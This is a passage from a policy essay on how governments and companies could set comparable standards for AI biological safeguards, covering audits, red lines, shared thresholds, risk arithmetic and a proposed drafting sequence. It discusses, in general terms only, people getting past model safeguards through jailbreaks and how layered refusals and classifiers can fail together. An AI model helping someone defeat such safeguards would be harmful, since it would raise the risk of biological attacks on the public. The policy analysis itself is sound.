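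Developers will also have to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The agency will also receive regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, which matters because several incidents in the past year began in internal tests.

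California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, rely on disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that neither requires an annual independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a broader move from relying on companies' own documents towards independent verification.

An audit can only be as strict as the rules it checks compliance with. Suppose the assistant's developer publishes a framework that tolerates a 1-in-50 chance of a major attack. An auditor could confirm that the company follows its framework perfectly without making the public any safer.

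The White House accord has a similar gap and less force, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Its main value may be that all six companies have now publicly accepted outside auditing, which makes it harder for them to argue that a legal duty to do so would be unworkable.

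| Process | Who drafted it | How others could object | What binds a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | 13 independent experts appointed by the Commission | Survey, workshops and working groups | The AI Act; signing the Code is one way to comply |
| Illinois, New York and California laws | State legislators | Lobbying and the ordinary legislative process | State law |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | An industry body and its members | Written comments to the Forum | Nothing, unless a company adopts the text |

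The Forum can work fastest and knows the most about the products, as with its jailbreak ratings. But its members are the companies that any strict rule would cost the most, and it doesn't have to answer outsiders' comments. The EU's process included many more critics, though a company with a full-time policy team can attend more workshops than a patients' group.

### GovAI's proposal for biological safeguards

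None of these texts explains how to tell whether one company's biological safeguards are better than another's. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, addresses this with seven recommendations under four principles.

| Principle | What developers would do | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Comparability | Report results on shared tests, broken down by type of biological risk, with false positives; report in a standard form how easily people can get past the safeguards and how the model performs once they have | 1–2 |
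| Attention to the deployment | Judge the safeguards separately for each major version of the product | 3 |
| Safeguards that change | Specify how requirements tighten as uplift grows within one capability tier; report how new findings alter the assessment | 4–5 |
| Protection for legitimate science | Give vetted researchers trusted access as models improve; add other oversight wherever this relaxes a restriction | 6–7 |

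The requirement to tighten safeguards within a tier fills a gap. A model that barely reaches OpenAI's High level gets the same label as one that falls just short of Critical, although the second may help an attacker far more. Under GovAI's scheme, a developer would have to state in advance how much stronger the second model's safeguards must be.

GovAI's first principle, comparability across companies, depends on a shared test. BioTIER, from Marshall and colleagues, is an obvious candidate, but it contains no jailbreaks. A developer would therefore need a second test to meet GovAI's second recommendation.

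GovAI also points out that today's evaluations concentrate on the model and neglect identity checks and monitoring after release. It sketches composite "safeguard levels" that would combine results from all the layers to show whether a deployment is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, made no claim about the best combination in its list of biological safeguards, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks.

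Averaging the scores of separate safeguards can overstate how well they work together. Suppose level 1 safeguards stop a lone novice, level 2 a biology graduate with some money, and level 3 an organised group. A developer's refusals and classifiers reach level 3, but its identity checks and monitoring reach only level 1. The average is level 2, which suggests the safeguards would stop the graduate. But if the graduate finds one trick that defeats both the refusals and the classifiers, the identity checks and monitoring are too weak to stop them. A composite level should therefore be based on an attack against all the layers together, and the separate scores should be used to find out what went wrong.

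GovAI calls its framework preliminary and says its recommendations are not a complete roadmap. The recommendations would make safeguards much easier to compare, but somebody would still have to decide which level is good enough.

### Red lines

Some campaigners want governments to start by defining outcomes that nobody may risk causing. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter launched in September 2025, asks governments to reach an international agreement on such limits by the end of 2026. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea to the treaties that ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines. Those treaties treat certain dangers as intolerable whatever the benefits.

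Governments that would argue for years over whether a 1 in 1,000 risk is acceptable might quickly agree that no company should release a system that can walk a novice through building a biological weapon. A clear ban is also easier for the public to understand and defend than a negotiated probability.

The objection is that, unlike a landmine, a general-purpose assistant can use the same knowledge to help with both vaccine research and weapons research. A determined attacker has some small chance of misusing any capable model, so a strict reading of a ban on contributing to a biological attack would cover almost every model on the market. A looser reading would ban only what companies say they already avoid. To apply the ban, an inspector would still need to know how much help is too much and how reliably the safeguards must block it.

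*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, tries to connect the two approaches. It proposes specific thresholds for dangers including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and advises policymakers to aim for good thresholds rather than perfect ones because the data are limited and the models keep improving. On this view, a red line is a political decision, and companies use a testable threshold, set with some caution, to judge when they have come too close to it.

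### A shared floor or a race to the minimum

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that when thresholds can't be compared, a company can adopt weaker ones while claiming to match its rivals, which then face pressure to weaken theirs too. A common minimum standard, measured the same way across companies, would expose the difference, and companies could still set stricter thresholds. In its framework, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its protections will reduce risk for society only if other organisations provide similar ones.

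Critics can object that a minimum standard every company accepts will be only as strict as the least careful company wants. The same paper gives an example from outside biology. For AI that speeds up AI research, it proposes the least strict of the companies' thresholds as common ground, which is progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. It calculates that Claude Mythos Preview improved on a model released about four months earlier at 2.66 times the trend. That rate is well below the proposed threshold but above the doubling in Anthropic's own policy, which also requires that AI plausibly caused much of the speed-up.

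One argument for an enforceable floor is that it protects people better than a stricter promise that a company can withdraw, as Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard follows a similar logic, since it includes only defences that other companies already use. Both points support having a floor, but not basing it on what companies have already agreed to. If the drafters start from a limit that a public body has chosen, the least careful company has much less influence on the standard.

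### Fixed numbers when the science keeps moving

A number in a law can be wrong, and in biology there is little data to correct it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* breaks a biological attack into stages and multiplies the chances of getting through each one. Suppose a novice has an 80% chance of making a workable plan, a 10% chance of then obtaining the pathogen, a 10% chance of preparing it and a 20% chance of releasing it effectively. The chance of getting through all four stages is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.16%.

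An assistant that makes planning certain to succeed raises the overall chance of success from 0.16% to only 0.2%. One that raises the chance of preparing the pathogen from 10% to 30% triples the overall chance, to 0.48%. The paper therefore proposes a floor that would count help at the hard, physical stages. For example, a model would cross the floor if the overall chance of success doubled in at least a tenth of the runs of a computer simulation based on experts' estimates.

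Nobody can apply this floor yet, because the experts' stage-by-stage estimates don't exist. There is also no biological test that covers the whole route, is accepted across companies and still leaves room for better models to score higher. Even the doubling is an unreliable trigger. In Anthropic's trials with experts, Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, while the newer Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful. With small samples and no published margins of error, the difference between 1.97 and 2 could easily be chance.

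This is a good argument against writing a particular test permanently into law, but not against a fixed limit on risk. A government can decide this year what chance of a major attack it will accept and let a technical body revise the tests as testing methods improve. The chairs of the EU chapter recommended something similar for the Code, with regular reviews, such as every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases.

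A technical body could still loosen the limit by choosing easier tests. To prevent that, it should run the old and new tests on the same models before switching, and publish how many models pass each one. If twice as many models pass the new test, the body has to explain why the old one was too strict.

### Publishing criteria without helping attackers

Companies sometimes keep biological tests secret because the questions could guide an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) suggests that companies instead publish a general account of each test and one sample question with the hazardous details removed. If a test is already public, the company would report its methods in full.

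Secrecy can also hide a poor test. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that methods and results were often very opaque, and says fear of helping attackers is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Companies could safely publish a pass mark, for example, because an attacker who knows that an assistant may fulfil at most 10 of 200 secret requests still doesn't know which ones it would fulfil.

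The breakdowns in GovAI's first recommendation are harder to standardize because they would reveal when a model does well overall but badly on one dangerous subject. Regulators need this information, but attackers could use it. Marshall and colleagues found such a subject and withheld its name. A standard could require developers to publish the lowest score without naming the subject, and to give the full breakdown to a government institute.

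### Attackers who can switch models

A strict national rule does little good if attackers can use a model made in another country. Timm and colleagues warn that someone blocked by one model could look for another that will help.

Suppose an attacker can try four equally capable assistants. Three have safeguards that leave the attacker a 1% chance of getting the help needed, and the fourth leaves a 50% chance. If the chances are independent, the attacker succeeds with at least one assistant 51.5% of the time (1 − 0.99³ × 0.5). Cutting the chance for one of the first three to 0.1% lowers this figure only to 51.0%, while cutting the chance for the fourth to 1% lowers it to 3.9%.

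This is the strongest practical reason for common rules, and it also limits what any one government can achieve. Lawyers disagree about whether the three US state laws amount to a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine considers them similar enough to act as one, since companies will offer their models in those states anyway, while Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork. The EU's list of signatories includes neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot, two leading Chinese developers of open-weight models, and no later law can recall weights that people have downloaded.

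National rules are still worthwhile because they cover the products most people use, and a large market can influence foreign companies that want to sell there. A common testing method is also easier to agree on than a common law. For example, the international working group that NTI convened with the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI is developing shared terms for biological evaluations along with its reporting template. There may be public support for more cooperation. In a poll commissioned by NTI and ReThink Media, 85% of registered US voters favoured working with China to reduce AI risks, though the question was too broad to show what they would give up for it.

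### A sequence for drafting one standard

The following sequence for biological safeguards combines the proposals and laws above. No organisation has adopted it, and the figures are invented.

1. **A government sets the limit.** It hears from citizens, health services, biologists and companies, then publishes the harm, the probability and its reasons. The UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event with more than 1,000 deaths as catastrophic, could supply the size of the harm. Suppose the limit is an added 1-in-1,000 chance of such an attack each year from all public assistants together. With ten developers and no overlap between their risks, each would get 1 in 10,000.

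2. **A technical panel turns the limit into a requirement.** Its members come from government, companies, universities and civil society, as did the 23 experts consulted on STREAM. Suppose each assistant attracts five serious attempts a year, and one working weapon in ten leads to a major attack. Each assistant may then raise an attacker's chance of building a weapon by 0.02 percentage points (5 × 0.0002 × 0.1 = 0.0001). The panel works out what safeguards would have to achieve to stay below that, separately for novices, trained biologists and organised groups. Where it has to guess, it publishes the guess.

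3. **Two teams try the tests on existing models.** They work separately, with the same secret requests and different graders. If one team finds that a model fulfils 8 of 200 requests and the other finds 25, the panel has to fix the test before anyone's release depends on it.

4. **The panel publishes a complete draft, with numbers, and answers objections in writing.** Companies can show how many legitimate questions the draft would make them block. Campaigners can challenge the assumed number of attempts. If the panel removes a number, as the drafters of the EU Code removed their performance indicators, it explains what will do the same job.

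5. **Vetted scientists get their own route.** The NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers based on how risky a tool is, with criteria for judging and verifying users. The panel could adapt these to general assistants, so that a vaccine laboratory isn't stuck with safeguards meant for anonymous strangers. Following GovAI, each relaxed restriction would bring closer monitoring.

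6. **The law names who checks and who acts.** Auditors confirm that the company ran the tests properly on every major version of the product, and a government institute repeats some of the tests itself. One named official has the power to declare that a model has crossed the limit, and the law fixes how long the company has to respond. Without this step, officials improvise. SecureBio cites reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to shut foreign nationals out of Claude Fable 5.

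7. **The government and the panel review the standard on fixed dates.** The panel updates the tests every year, with old and new versions run side by side. The government reconsiders the limit itself less often, perhaps every two years, and only after another public hearing. Serious incidents trigger an earlier review, but a company that has just failed a test can't ask for one.
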